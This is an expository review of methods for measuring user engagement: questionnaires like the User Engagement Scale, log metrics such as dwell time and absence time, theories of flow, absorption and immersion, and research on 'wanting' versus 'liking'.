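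An experiment by Warnock and Lalmas is harder to explain away. They gave people two versions of the same web pages, one deliberately made ugly, but the aesthetic appeal subscale detected no difference. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the participants were American and the pages came from Wikipedia and the BBC. Participants rated Wikipedia as less appealing, perhaps because they knew it well enough to notice that its design looked wrong. In the British news study, though, O'Brien and Cairns thought familiarity had made the BBC site look better. Familiarity might have both effects, but somebody would need to test this before using it to defend the subscale.

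### Use with chat assistants

Much of the recent work with chat assistants uses the scale to evaluate a product rather than to test whether the scale suits chat. For example, *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) gave the 30-item version to people who had practised interviewing patients. It checked reliability with Cronbach's alpha, an older statistic similar to omega. Alpha can show that the items in a subscale correlate, but not that the four subscales are the right ones for an AI tutor.

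*Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) studied mental health support chatbots designed as clones of their users. It adapted the short form by putting "the chatbot" into the statements, and added the cognitive and affective questions from TWEETS. This small change in wording can alter what a statement means. Someone who reads "The chatbot was attractive" might think of the screen design or of the character they were talking to, which in this study was a version of themselves.

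The scale's topics are also a poor fit for chat. Aesthetic appeal makes up a quarter of the overall score, although many assistants are little more than a text box. O'Brien removed the aesthetic items from a later study because they didn't suit audio and text, and the same argument applies to chat. The scale has no items on whether the assistant understood the person, or whether its replies were coherent or seemed trustworthy.

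O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing the scale's reliability and validity again when it is translated into a new language. *Prevention of postpartum depression via a digital acceptance and commitment therapy-based intervention*, a protocol for an Italian pilot study, found no Italian version of the short form and planned to use back-translation, in which one person translates the items and another translates them back as a check. This can catch errors of meaning, but it does not test reliability or validity.

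*Acceptability of a Conversational Agent–Led Digital Program for Anxiety* gives the percentage of people who agreed or disagreed with the items in each subscale. Reporting the subscales separately keeps absorption distinct from reward, and the percentages show when opinion is split, which a mean would hide.

Researchers are also writing new questionnaires. *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale* (2022) tested an 11-item scale for chatbots that measures usability rather than engagement. *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience* (2025) used factor analysis to test new scales for systems that hold spoken role-plays and discussions with English learners. *Development and Validation of the Generative AI Engagement Scale* tested its scale on 414 people. That scale covers how often people use generative AI and how they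 interact with it, for example how precise they are. Despite its name, it measures reported behaviour, so there is no reason to expect its scores to match those of the User Engagement Scale.

### Is it worth asking people?

O'Brien and Toms argue for a questionnaire mainly because logs and sensors record what happens during a session but not what the person thinks or feels. A question about confusion can show in a few seconds whether somebody who spent a long time on one screen was fascinated or lost. Questionnaires are also cheap and don't require anyone to wear a sensor that might spoil the experience.

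However, the answers depend on how and when researchers ask. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment by Kelly and colleagues in which people rated their experiences more favourably when they answered on a computer. They also warn that people may answer differently straight after using a system than after a test of what they learned from it. In the original shopping surveys, respondents had to remember purchases that could be months old. A vague memory of a successful purchase could easily raise the scores for both attention and usability, and factor analysis could not distinguish this from a real connection between the two.

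Self-report is therefore most useful for recent feelings, such as frustration or interest, which people know best themselves. It is much weaker evidence of what they achieved. *When Avatars Have Personality* goes too far when it takes the reward score of 4.83 to suggest that its approach "holds immense value for medical education". Doctors can find a simulation very rewarding without getting better at talking to patients, and only a test of their skills would show whether they had improved.

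A questionnaire also gives a single summary of an experience that may have changed a lot. The viewer with the short-video app might have been delighted for ten minutes and restless for thirty, and could rate interest at 3, just as they might after an evening that was mildly interesting throughout. Asking every few minutes would show the change but would also interrupt the absorption the scale is supposed to measure.

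## Measuring engagement from logs: from a single session to loyalty

Logs can record a session second by second without interrupting it, and can record the same person's sessions for months. Lalmas and colleagues define user engagement as the quality of an experience that emphasises its positive aspects, in particular the desire to use an application longer and repeatedly. Logs show whether people use an application this way, but researchers have to infer whether they want to.

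### Sessions, weeks and networks

A taxonomy associated with Lalmas and colleagues groups log metrics by whether they cover one session, several sessions or a network of sites. Suppose the viewer who wanted a recipe for dal opens the short-video app three times in a week. On Monday she uses it from 9:00 to 9:40 pm, views 50 videos and taps on four. On Tuesday she uses it from 6:00 to 6:02 pm to check the quantities, and views one video and taps on it. On Friday she uses it from 9:00 to 9:30 pm, views 27 videos and taps on one.

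| Scope | Metric | Definition | Her week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Clicks | Number of clicks or taps in the session | 2 on average |
| One session | Click depth | Number of pages or items viewed in the session | 26 on average |
| One session | Dwell time | End of the session minus its start | 24 minutes on average |
| Several sessions | Return rate | Users who come back within a set period ÷ all users who visited | She counts as a returning user |
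| Several sessions | Days active | Number of days with at least one session | 3 out of 7 |
| Several sessions | Absence time | Start of the next session minus the end of the last | 20 h 20 min, then 74 h 58 min |
| Network | Share of time elsewhere | Time on the company's other sites ÷ time on all its sites | 0, if she uses only this app |

All of these depend on how the analyst decides when a session ends. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, end a session on Microsoft's search engine Bing after 30 minutes of inactivity. If the viewer had taken a 35-minute phone call on Monday, that rule would have split her evening into two sessions separated by a 35-minute absence. A one-hour cutoff would have counted it as one session.

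Dwell time also needs a rule for what counts as activity. Mozilla's *Engagement metrics* describes a counter in the Firefox browser that adds one tick for every five-second window in which the user does something that could interact with the page or the browser, and one more when the activity stops. This records physical input precisely but is only a rough measure of attention. Somebody who scrolls continuously for a minute gets about 13 ticks, while somebody who spends a minute reading a difficult paragraph without touching anything may get one or two. Moving the mouse over the window counts even if the person is working in another program.

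Lehmann (2015), in *From site to inter-site user engagement*, found that users multitask within online sessions and that this affects how researchers should interpret the metrics. For example, a shopper with three tabs open might leave one shop for ten minutes to compare prices and then come back to buy. That shop's log shows a long pause, which looks the same as if the shopper had lost interest or stepped away from the computer.

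### Why mail and news look different

In *Models of user engagement* (2012), Lehmann, Lalmas and colleagues argue against using one fixed set of metrics for every website, because engagement depends on what the site offers. They analysed online services using three kinds of metric. Popularity metrics measure a site's total use, such as its number of users or visits. Activity metrics measure what people do during a visit, such as click depth and dwell time. Loyalty metrics measure how regularly people come back, such as return rate and days active.

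A site can do well on one kind of engagement and badly on another. Email arrives at unpredictable times and usually concerns the recipient, so we'd expect people to check it most days but often stay only a minute or two. A news site may get a surge of visitors after an election, many of whom read one article and don't return until the next big story. The mail site would then have high loyalty but low activity per visit, while the news site would have high popularity but lower loyalty. These patterns don't show which site is better, so if a company ranked its services by dwell time, the ranking would mostly reflect what kind of service each one is.

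Lehmann and colleagues found that fairly simple models could describe these patterns, including models that account for types of user and changes over time. Types of user matter because averages can hide them. If 10% of a site's users come on all 30 days of the month and the rest come on only one, the average is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 days active. Another site where nearly everybody comes on about four days would have almost the same average, but no core of daily users and few people who try it once and leave.

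Usage also varies by day. Use of office software falls at weekends, and use of a football site rises on match days. An analyst who compares a Saturday with a Tuesday can easily mistake this normal variation for a change in engagement.

### Leaving one site for another

A company that owns many sites has another reason to distrust site-by-site metrics. Dwell time on its home page, for example, will fall if the page gets better at directing people to the article they want. Yom-Tov, Lalmas and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring inter-site engagement*, observe that large providers usually study and optimise each site separately, although they want to engage people across the whole network.

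Lehmann, Lalmas and colleagues (2013), in *Networked user engagement*, treat the sites as nodes in a network and the traffic between them as the links. They applied this method to 728 Yahoo! services, using a sample of 2 million users and 25 million sessions. One standard way to describe such a network is its density, the share of possible links that carry any traffic. For $n$ sites, counting each direction separately, this is

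$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{number of links with traffic}}{n(n-1)}.$$

If four sites have traffic along six of their twelve possible links, the density is 0.5. A higher density means that people move between more of the sites. This could be because the sites interest them, or because of where companies put hyperlinks, since a prominent link to the sports pages will send some people there by accident. Lehmann's thesis found that engagement depends on a site's link structure as well as on its content and the user's own interests.

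### Absence time

In *Absence time and user engagement* (2013), Dupret and Lalmas proposed evaluating ranking functions, the rules that order search results, by the time until a person's next visit, reasoning that people whose visit went well will come back sooner. They tried the measure on a version of Yahoo! Answers, a site where people answered one another's questions.

Simply averaging absence times is misleading, because some people haven't come back by the time the study ends. Suppose five people try each of two ranking functions, and the log covers the following week.

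| Ranking function | Days until return | Not back after 7 days | Average among those who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 | 2 people | 2.3 days |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1 person | 3.3 days |

The average makes B look worse, although the only difference is that one more person came back. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this mistake. It counts each person as absent for as long as the log covers them and doesn't assume anything about when they will return. If $T$ is the absence time, the survival function

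$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

is the probability that a person is still away after time $t$. After seven days it is 40% for A and 20% for B, and at no point are more people away under B than under A. In medicine a long survival time is good news, whereas here it means that people are staying away.

The same method can estimate how a feature of the visit relates to the speed of return. A common model is

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta x},$$

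where $h$ is the rate at which people who are still away return at time $t$, $h_0$ is the rate when $x = 0$, and $x$ is the feature of interest. For example, $x$ could be 1 for people who saw the new ranking and 0 for everybody else. If $e^{\beta} = 1.1$, people who saw the new ranking return at a rate 10% higher at every point in time.

In *On Correlation of Absence Time and Search Effectiveness*, Chakraborty, Radlinski and colleagues tested absence time on 21 web search experiments, which covered changes such as new rankings and interfaces. Experts had judged each change after a thorough analysis of many other metrics, and absence time agreed with them in 14 of the 21 cases. This is weak evidence for absence time, because a measure with a 50% chance of agreeing with the experts in each case would agree in 14 or more about 9% of the time. The experts could also have been wrong in some of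 the other seven cases.

A second finding makes absence time harder to interpret. Chakraborty and colleagues found that people tend to return sooner after sessions with more queries and clicks. Those sessions may have been more rewarding. Heavy users may also search a lot in every session and come back often, whatever the quality of the results. Or people may come back soon because they ran out of time before finding what they needed. The last possibility is the most troubling, because a search engine would then score better on absence time when it failed its users.

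### The Bing bug

Microsoft tests changes to Bing in controlled experiments that randomly assign users to the current version or a changed one. To decide which version is better, it needs a number that represents the aim of the experiment, which Kohavi and colleagues call an overall evaluation criterion. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search, so queries and revenue were the obvious criteria.

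A bug in one experiment showed users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

People searched again because the first results didn't help them, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts were now more relevant compared with the results around them. If Bing had treated the increases in searches and advert clicks as signs of success, it would have chosen to make its search engine worse. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere.

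A small laboratory experiment by Smith supports this explanation. She had 36 volunteers search with systems whose quality she deliberately varied across three levels, and people using degraded systems submitted queries faster.

To see what went wrong with the criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split Bing's monthly queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

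Only distinct queries count, so repeating the same query within half an hour doesn't add to the total. The number of users in an experiment doesn't measure quality, because the experiment's design determines that number. If Bing assigns half of its users to each version, the two groups will be about the same size however good the new version is. A large difference in size probably means something is wrong with the experiment.

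Sessions per user should go up, assuming satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should usually go down, because a good search engine gets people to their answer quickly.

As an invented example, suppose that before the bug the average user had ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries. With the bug, sessions fall to 9.5 and queries per session rise to 2.32, which makes about 22 queries. Total queries rise by 10%, even though users need more attempts to find things and come back less often.

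Fewer queries per session can also be a bad sign. Suppose three people search for a clinic's opening hours. One finds them with a single query, another gives up after a single query, and the third needs four queries. The average is two. If the search engine improves and the third person needs two queries, the average falls to 1.33. But if it gets worse and the third person also gives up after one query, the average falls further, to 1. Kohavi and colleagues therefore say that queries per session should be as low as possible only if people complete their task.

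Kohavi and colleagues would rather count queries per task, but a log doesn't show where one task ends and another begins. This also distorts sessions per user. Somebody who fails to find a clinic's opening hours and tries again 45 minutes later has had two sessions, so the failure raises a metric meant to measure satisfaction. Counting tasks instead would fix this, and Kohavi and colleagues say they would optimise tasks per user if they had a good way to identify tasks.

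A search engine that pays for adverts to attract users can make the same mistake if it bids more for adverts that lead to sessions with many queries. Kohavi and colleagues warn that such sessions may be long because the adverts took people to mediocre results. Viewing more items in a session on a short-video app doesn't suggest failure in the same way, because the person may have no task to finish.

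Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion, and they advise against changes that raise revenue but reduce sessions per user. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from a later book, describes an experiment in which revenue rose dramatically without significantly degrading the metrics of user experience, including sessions per user. That is a much better result than the bug produced, but a small fall in return visits is still possible and may be hard to detect. For several of Bing's key metrics, Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment longer didn't make the estimated effect any more precise.

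### What return visits establish

Sessions per user and absence time are useful measures of satisfaction only if satisfaction affects whether people come back. *Effects of Search Success on Search Engine Re-Use* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2011) tested this by following a large group of search engine users through their logs. The study divided users into stationary users, whose behaviour varies around a stable level, and non-stationary users, whose behaviour drifts over time. Among stationary users, recent changes in the rate of satisfaction correlated moderately with changes in the rate of return. Among non-stationary users, the two rates changed together in the same direction.

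The result for stationary users is the more convincing of the two, because two things that both drift over time can easily appear related when they aren't. For example, a student settling into a new course might get better at searching and also need to search more often, without either change causing the other. Even the correlation among stationary users could have another cause, since the study didn't randomly assign people to good or bad results. The study also inferred satisfaction from the logs instead of asking people, and a search that looks successful in a log may not have felt successful to the user.

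Hu and colleagues found that some effects were stronger for a smaller search engine than for the clear market leader, although success mattered for both. A plausible reason is that the smaller engine's users know about the leader and can easily switch to it after a few bad searches, while many of the leader's users may never consider an alternative. If so, return visits are a weaker sign of satisfaction for the dominant product.

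Habit can also explain return visits. Teevan, Adar and colleagues (2007), in *Information Re-Retrieval*, analysed a year of Yahoo! searches by 114 people and found that as many as 40% of queries were attempts to find something again. Somebody who types the name of her bank into the same search engine every morning counts as very loyal by any of the metrics above. But she would probably do the same with any engine that worked, and may hardly notice which one she is using.

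Some people have no real choice about using a product. An employee logs in to the company's expenses system to get his money back, and a pupil opens a homework app because her teacher checks. People stay with an email provider partly because everybody they know has their address. The number of days active could be high in all three cases even if the users hated the product.

Leaving is ambiguous too. According to *Why Searchers Switch* (Guo, White and colleagues, 2011), people switch search engines in the middle of a session because they are dissatisfied, want to cover a topic more broadly, want to check what they found, or prefer another engine. Some switch by accident. A journalist who checks a fact on a second search engine may have been satisfied with the first.

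Random assignment deals with some of these problems. If Bing randomly chooses which users get a change to the product, the groups with and without it will contain about the same proportion of people with strong habits or no alternative. If one group then comes back more often, the difference is due to either the change or chance. The experiment still doesn't show why the change had this effect. Better search results might bring people back, but so might more notifications, or results so incomplete that people have to search again later.

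Companies usually treat a rise in return visits as good news, but *What is user engagement?*, the review of 241 articles, notes that some researchers study high engagement as addictive use and want to reduce it. A log of return visits can't show which view is right for a particular person. Such a log is most informative when people can easily go elsewhere and the company hasn't changed how often it reminds them to come back, because then they at least had to choose the product again.

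## Attention: flow, cognitive absorption and immersion

Session logs measure attention as time spent, while the focused-attention questions on the User Engagement Scale measure how absorbed somebody was. A person who leaves short videos playing while he cooks dinner can log 40 minutes and take in almost nothing, while somebody reading a two-minute poem may be completely absorbed.

Deep absorption can also distort people's estimates of how long they watched. The viewer who was so absorbed that she would have guessed 15 minutes had watched for 40. If a survey relied on such estimates, the most absorbed people might well give the least accurate answers.

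Three theories of deep attention recur in research on engagement: flow, cognitive absorption and immersion. They overlap a lot, but they treat enjoyment differently. Researchers can test whether absorption and enjoyment go together only if enjoyment isn't already part of the definition of absorption.

### Flow

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi based the idea of flow on interviews about positive experiences, such as playing chess. People in flow are so involved in an activity that they stop caring about anything else. Jennett, Cox and colleagues (2008) list eight components of flow in *Measuring and Defining the Experience of Immersion in Games*. Three are conditions the activity has to meet: clear goals, immediate feedback, and a challenge that matches the person's skill. A climber, for example, knows where the top is and feels at once whether a hold is good. She will probably be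 bored if the route is too easy and anxious if it is too hard.

The other five components describe the resulting experience. People concentrate hard, feel in control, stop being self-conscious, lose their normal sense of time, and find the activity rewarding in itself.

Researchers who applied flow to computer use in the early 1990s defined it in different ways. *Time Flies When You're Having Fun* (Agarwal and Karahanna, 2000) reviews their work. Trevino and Webster kept control, focused attention, curiosity and intrinsic interest, but dropped the altered sense of time. In a later study of 43 email users, Webster and colleagues couldn't separate curiosity from intrinsic interest, perhaps because the sample was small. Ghani and Deshpande reduced flow to concentration and enjoyment, and treated challenge and control as causes of it.

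Hoffman and Novak went furthest, treating control, curiosity, interest and even focused attention as causes of flow. To test their model, they and a colleague gave more than 1,600 people a description of flow and asked, among other things, whether they had ever experienced it on the Web. This method avoids arguments about the components of flow, but it relies on everyone understanding the description the same way.

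Findings about flow online are therefore hard to compare. Ghani and Deshpande, for instance, count enjoyment as part of flow, so it would be true by definition that people in flow enjoy themselves.

### Cognitive absorption

Agarwal and Karahanna wanted to explain why people come to see software as useful and easy to use. They proposed that one cause is cognitive absorption, "a state of deep involvement with software", which has five dimensions:

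- temporal dissociation, or not noticing time pass
- focused immersion, or ignoring other demands on one's attention
- heightened enjoyment
- control, or feeling in charge of the interaction
- curiosity

Agarwal and Karahanna tested their model on 288 business students, everyone present in a statistics class on the day of the survey. The students answered questions about the Web, including 20 on cognitive absorption that the researchers had refined in two pilot studies. In the model, absorption makes the Web seem easier to use and more useful, and these two beliefs make people intend to use it. Seeming easier to use also makes the Web seem more useful.

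Agarwal and Karahanna argue that absorption makes software seem easier to use because a task feels less taxing when people give it their full attention and enjoy it. They also think that people feel some pressure to justify their time, so somebody who has spent hours enjoying the Web will conclude that it must be useful. If they are right, absorption can raise perceived usefulness even when the software hasn't helped with anything.

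The survey supported the proposed relationships after controlling for people's confidence with computers. Tourinho and de Oliveira (2019), in *Time flies when you are having fun*, repeated the study with social media and found broadly similar results, although some results for usefulness, confidence and willingness to try new technology differed. Almeida Lima, Bellei and colleagues (2024), in *Time Flies When You Are Having Fun*, adapted the questions to ChatGPT and found support for all the original hypotheses.

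These results show that the answers correlate as the model predicts, but not that absorption comes first. The students answered everything in one sitting, and software that is easy to use may just be easier to get absorbed in. Agarwal and Karahanna mention earlier researchers who proposed this, and say they weren't trying to show that their model is better than the alternatives. Repeating the same kind of survey with ChatGPT doesn't settle the question either. The original survey also didn't test whether people were justifying the time they spent. An experiment could test this by making the same tool more or less absorbing, then measuring both how useful people thought it was and how much they got done.

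### Immersion

Jennett and colleagues use "immersion" to mean how involved a person is in a computer game on a particular occasion. They build on Brown and Cairns's interviews with seven gamers, which suggested three levels of immersion. At the first, engagement, players put time and effort into learning the game. At the second, engrossment, the game affects their emotions and they stop noticing the controls. The third, total immersion, when nothing but the game seems to matter, is rare and brief.

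Unlike flow, immersion comes in degrees. A player can be quite immersed and still remember that she has a bus to catch. Immersion also doesn't require clear goals, quick feedback or a fair challenge. Jennett and colleagues give the example of *Myst IV*, a puzzle game in which players have to work out what to do and may not see the consequences of an action until much later. Players can also enjoy losing to a monster too strong for them.

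Jennett and colleagues object that cognitive absorption is a general attitude to technology rather than an experience at a particular time. Agarwal and Karahanna call it a state, but they asked students about the Web in general, so the objection applies more to their survey than to their definition.

Jennett and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire of 32 statements about a single session, drawing on cognitive absorption and the gamers' interviews, and added an overall rating from 1 to 10. They then looked for signs of immersion that didn't depend on self-report.

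In the first experiment, 40 students arranged the pieces of a tangram puzzle into a fox. Some then played the shooting game *Half-Life*, while others clicked on squares that appeared on a screen. After ten minutes they filled in the questionnaire, and after ten more they made the fox again. The researchers expected immersed people to be slower because they would need time to readjust to the real world.

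The players scored 69.6 out of 128 for immersion, and the people clicking squares scored 52.5. Nearly everybody made the fox faster the second time, but those who were more immersed improved less (correlation −0.45). Each extra point of immersion went with 4.2 seconds less improvement.

If immersion caused this, the 17-point gap between the groups should have reduced the players' improvement by roughly 70 seconds. Jennett and colleagues found no such difference, and no significant correlation among the people clicking squares. They suggest that the game may have stopped players from thinking about the puzzle in the meantime, which would be a different effect from needing time to readjust. Alternatively, people who are quick at puzzles, and so had little room to improve, may also get more immersed in games.

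The second experiment tracked the eyes of 41 people doing the same two activities. Jennett and colleagues thought immersed players might fix their gaze on fewer points per second, because their attention narrows, or on more, because they try to take in the whole scene. They conclude that eye movements can serve as an objective measure of immersion, but a change in either direction would have fitted one of their predictions.

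Some people also reported being immersed in clicking squares, a task meant to be dull. The third experiment therefore varied the pace of the task and measured people's moods. Jennett and colleagues conclude that immersion isn't only positive, since it can also involve strong anxiety and other negative emotions.

### The short immersion questionnaire

Cutting and colleagues developed their short form using answers from 3,539 people who had played a total of 669 different games. Its 11 items fall into three groups: involvement (focus, motivation and enjoyment), real-world dissociation (forgetting one's surroundings and everyday concerns) and challenge (difficulty and suspense about doing well).

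In a test, 164 people played one of two versions of *Two Dots*, a puzzle game about joining dots of the same colour. In the dull version, all the dots were the same colour and players had unlimited moves. The overall score is the average of all 11 items, so one can calculate how much each group of items contributed to the difference in score between the versions.

| Items | Number | Dull version | Engaging version | Contribution to the difference |
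|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | 4 | 3.38 | 4.08 | 0.25 |
| Real-world dissociation | 4 | 2.70 | 3.07 | 0.13 |
| Challenge | 3 | 2.22 | 3.14 | 0.25 |
| Overall | 11 | 2.82 | 3.46 | 0.64 |

Nearly 40% of the difference comes from the questions about challenge, since the dull version had almost no challenge left. The overall score therefore partly measures how hard a game is. People's awareness of the real world changed much less.

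### Where enjoyment comes in

| | Flow | Cognitive absorption | Immersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Demanding activities such as chess | Software in general | One session of a computer game |
| Challenge matched to skill | Required | Not required | Not required, but challenge raises the questionnaire score |
| Altered sense of time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enjoyment | Part of the definition | One of the five dimensions | Separate in the definition, but included in the questionnaire |
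| Can it be unpleasant? | Not overall | Only if the other dimensions outweigh low enjoyment | Yes |

A high score for cognitive absorption isn't independent evidence of enjoyment, because enjoyment is part of the score, just as use is part of some definitions of engagement. Even if the five dimensions had equal variance and were completely unrelated, their simple average would correlate with enjoyment at

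$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45.$$

The solution is to keep the dimensions separate. Temporal dissociation and focused immersion can be evidence of enjoyment if they predict users' answers to separate questions about enjoyment.

The total immersion score has the same problem, even though the definition of immersion leaves open whether people enjoy themselves. Both the long and the short questionnaire include the item "I enjoyed playing the game."

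In the three-factor model that Cutting and colleagues chose from their factor analysis, the enjoyment item had the strongest loading on involvement of all 31 items on the long questionnaire, at 0.85. Its loading on dissociation was only 0.12. Enjoyment therefore seems to go more with feeling focused and motivated than with forgetting the outside world. The factors may correlate, so the low loading doesn't show that dissociation and enjoyment are unrelated. Most people play games they expect to like, so the link between focus and enjoyment could be weaker for a feed they open out of habit.

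### Absorption that people regret

Slot machines are a well-known case of absorption that people don't value. Natasha Dow Schüll, an anthropologist who studied gambling in Las Vegas, describes a "machine zone" that slot machines are designed to draw people into. As *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (Baughan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarises her account, gamblers experience the zone as nearly identical to flow, except that they end up feeling depleted rather than affirmed. Some gambling researchers call this kind of absorption "dark flow".

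A player who feels depleted at the end may have enjoyed playing, or may have felt a strong pull to continue but little pleasure, which researchers call wanting without liking. Either way, the player would give the same answer to a question about losing track of time.

Baughan and colleagues studied a similar state on Twitter. They call it normative dissociation, meaning everyday absorption in which people become less aware of themselves and feel less in control. People sometimes seek it out, for example by going to see a film, and sometimes slip into it, like a driver who can't remember the last few miles of motorway.

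For four weeks, 43 people in the US used Chirp, a Twitter app built for the study, spending one week with each of its four versions. One version had lists, which split the feed by topic, and a label that marked where already-seen tweets began. Another had a page of usage statistics and a message every 20 minutes asking whether the person wanted to continue. A third had all of these features, and the fourth had none.

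The Chirp app asked people, after three minutes of use and every 15 minutes after that, how far they agreed that they were using it "without really paying attention to what I am doing". Eighteen of the 43 participants agreed at least once, and together they agreed 58 times. Average answers were low, at 1.71 out of 5 when the lists were available and 1.45 when the statistics and time messages were available. Asking after only three minutes may have missed absorption that would have developed later.

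The question also measures only one kind of absorption. Baughan and colleagues adapted it from a set of questions about obliviousness, in a questionnaire that covers absorption separately. Someone gripped by an argument on Twitter could truthfully disagree, because she is paying close attention to what she is reading. Someone who scrolls while thinking about work would agree, but he may be deeply absorbed in those thoughts, so the time in his log doesn't show that the tweets held his attention.

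Baughan and colleagues also interviewed 11 of the participants, and seven described dissociating on social media. One had been so absorbed that two hours passed, and was sometimes angry about the lost time. Another compared using Twitter to reading a book, and said it involved real people and real content. A third liked watching YouTube with coffee after lunch, but relied on calendar reminders to stop. The Conversation's *Why it's important to think about social media use*, an article about the study, reports that people were often disappointed after being absorbed, but that some found the time meaningful.

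Baughan and colleagues report that their design changes reduced dissociation. The interviews support this to some extent, since several people said that the lists or the label helped them stop. The statistical evidence is weaker. On any usual version of their model, the estimated effect of reading from lists is less than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. They also averaged each person's answers over the day, so someone who read both a list and the main feed on the same day got the same score for both.

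They also argue that platforms can't assume people stay by choice, because dissociation by definition reduces self-awareness and control. If so, long sessions are weaker evidence of what people prefer. But defining dissociation this way doesn't show that users lost control, and the study didn't measure whether mindless users were less able to stop. Thirteen participants used the 20-minute message to leave, on 28 occasions. In 22 of those cases they had already dismissed it at least once, which could be a failure of self-control or a decision to read a bit longer.

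### Does effortless scrolling count as flow?

Defenders of flow can reply that mindless scrolling is not flow. It has no clear goal, and watching the next clip takes no skill, so there is no challenge for skill to match. People who regret scrolling are therefore not a counterexample to the claim that flow is rewarding.

This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use absorption as evidence of enjoyment. If flow requires challenge and reward, a long session or a lost sense of time isn't enough to show that somebody was in flow. People felt immersed while clicking squares, which suggests that absorption doesn't need much challenge.

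Nor would the short immersion questionnaire reliably tell the difference. Suppose that a researcher adapts it to a short-video app, and that a viewer gives the highest score on every item about involvement and dissociation except enjoyment. She gets the lowest possible score for enjoyment and for each of the three challenge items. Her overall score is

$$\frac{7 \times 5 + 1 \times 1 + 3 \times 1}{11} \approx 3.5,$$

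which is slightly higher than the average for the engaging version of *Two Dots*. She would count as more immersed than a typical player of a popular puzzle game, although she had no challenge and didn't enjoy herself. Cutting and colleagues note that challenge matters less for immersion in films, so a researcher might reasonably drop those three items for video. Her score would then rise to 4.5.

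## Wanting without liking: use that is not enjoyed

People can spend an evening absorbed in videos that give them little pleasure. One possible reason is that different brain systems draw us towards a reward and make it pleasant. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". A cue, such as the smell of bread, can set off "wanting" without any conscious goal. The quotation marks distinguish it from ordinary desire, such as wanting to learn Spanish, where a person has a goal in mind and could describe it. A less confusing name for "wanting" in this sense is incentive wanting.

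### Measuring the two in animals

Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies make similar faces. Researchers can put sugar solution straight into a rat's mouth and record its reactions, which measures liking without requiring the rat to do anything to get the sugar. They measure wanting by what an animal does to get a reward, such as how fast it runs or how hard it works.

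In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to send signals, produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments that contradicted this view. Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains most involved in reward. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they reacted as positively as normal rats to sugar solution in their mouths.

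Rats' facial reactions follow the value of a taste to the animal, so lip-licking is not just a reflex like a knee jerk. The same kind of rat could learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped at it. A drug that makes food tastier without acting on dopamine also increased the rats' positive reactions. Nobody can check what a rat feels, though.

Mice with extra dopamine work harder for sweet rewards, but they don't lick their lips more when they get them. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, which reviews this research, concludes that changing dopamine doesn't reliably change liking in animals or people.

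Mice without dopamine can learn where food is, so an inability to learn probably doesn't explain why they fail to seek it. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes a test on mice engineered to have no dopamine. After a dose of caffeine made them active, the mice learned where to find food in a T-shaped maze. They showed what they had learned on a later day, when a drug had restored their dopamine.

It is less clear that dopamine makes rewards more attractive. *Putting desire on a budget* describes work by Salamone and colleagues in which changing dopamine didn't alter which food animals preferred when none of it required work. When the better food did require work, more dopamine made animals work harder for it. Dopamine may therefore mostly affect how much effort an animal will make. If so, these experiments are less relevant to apps, which open with a single tap.

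There is some evidence from people too. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, drugs that block dopamine reduce how much people say they want more of a food or drug, but not how much they say they like it. In the same review's account, wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and wanting and liking often diverge because something has interfered with the dopamine system. That explanation doesn't apply to an ordinary person watching short videos, so a gap between wanting and liking would need some other cause.

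### Incentive sensitisation

In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed a cause of wanting without liking in drug addiction. When vulnerable people take a drug repeatedly, especially in binges with breaks between them, their dopamine system becomes more reactive to the drug and to cues associated with it. Because dopamine affects wanting rather than liking, people want the drug more when they encounter the cues, but don't enjoy it more. This change, called incentive sensitisation, can last for years after somebody quits, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

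The theory doesn't require liking to fall. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for the common misunderstanding that it does, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. They cite a ten-year study of heavy drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high. Wanting therefore usually grows out of proportion to liking, and "wanting without liking" is the extreme case.

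In the most extreme case, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, in rats while the rats were near an electrified rod. The rats kept touching the rod despite the shocks and climbed over a barrier to reach it. This shows that an animal can want something that only hurts it, but *Wanting what hurts*, a more recent study, points out that no addicted person has ever received this kind of stimulation.

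Some of the best evidence from people comes from the side effects of Parkinson's medication. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop, binge on food or use the internet. So a change in dopamine can make people use the internet compulsively. But a drug caused the change in these patients, and explaining ordinary app use this way would require evidence that the app itself can cause such a change.

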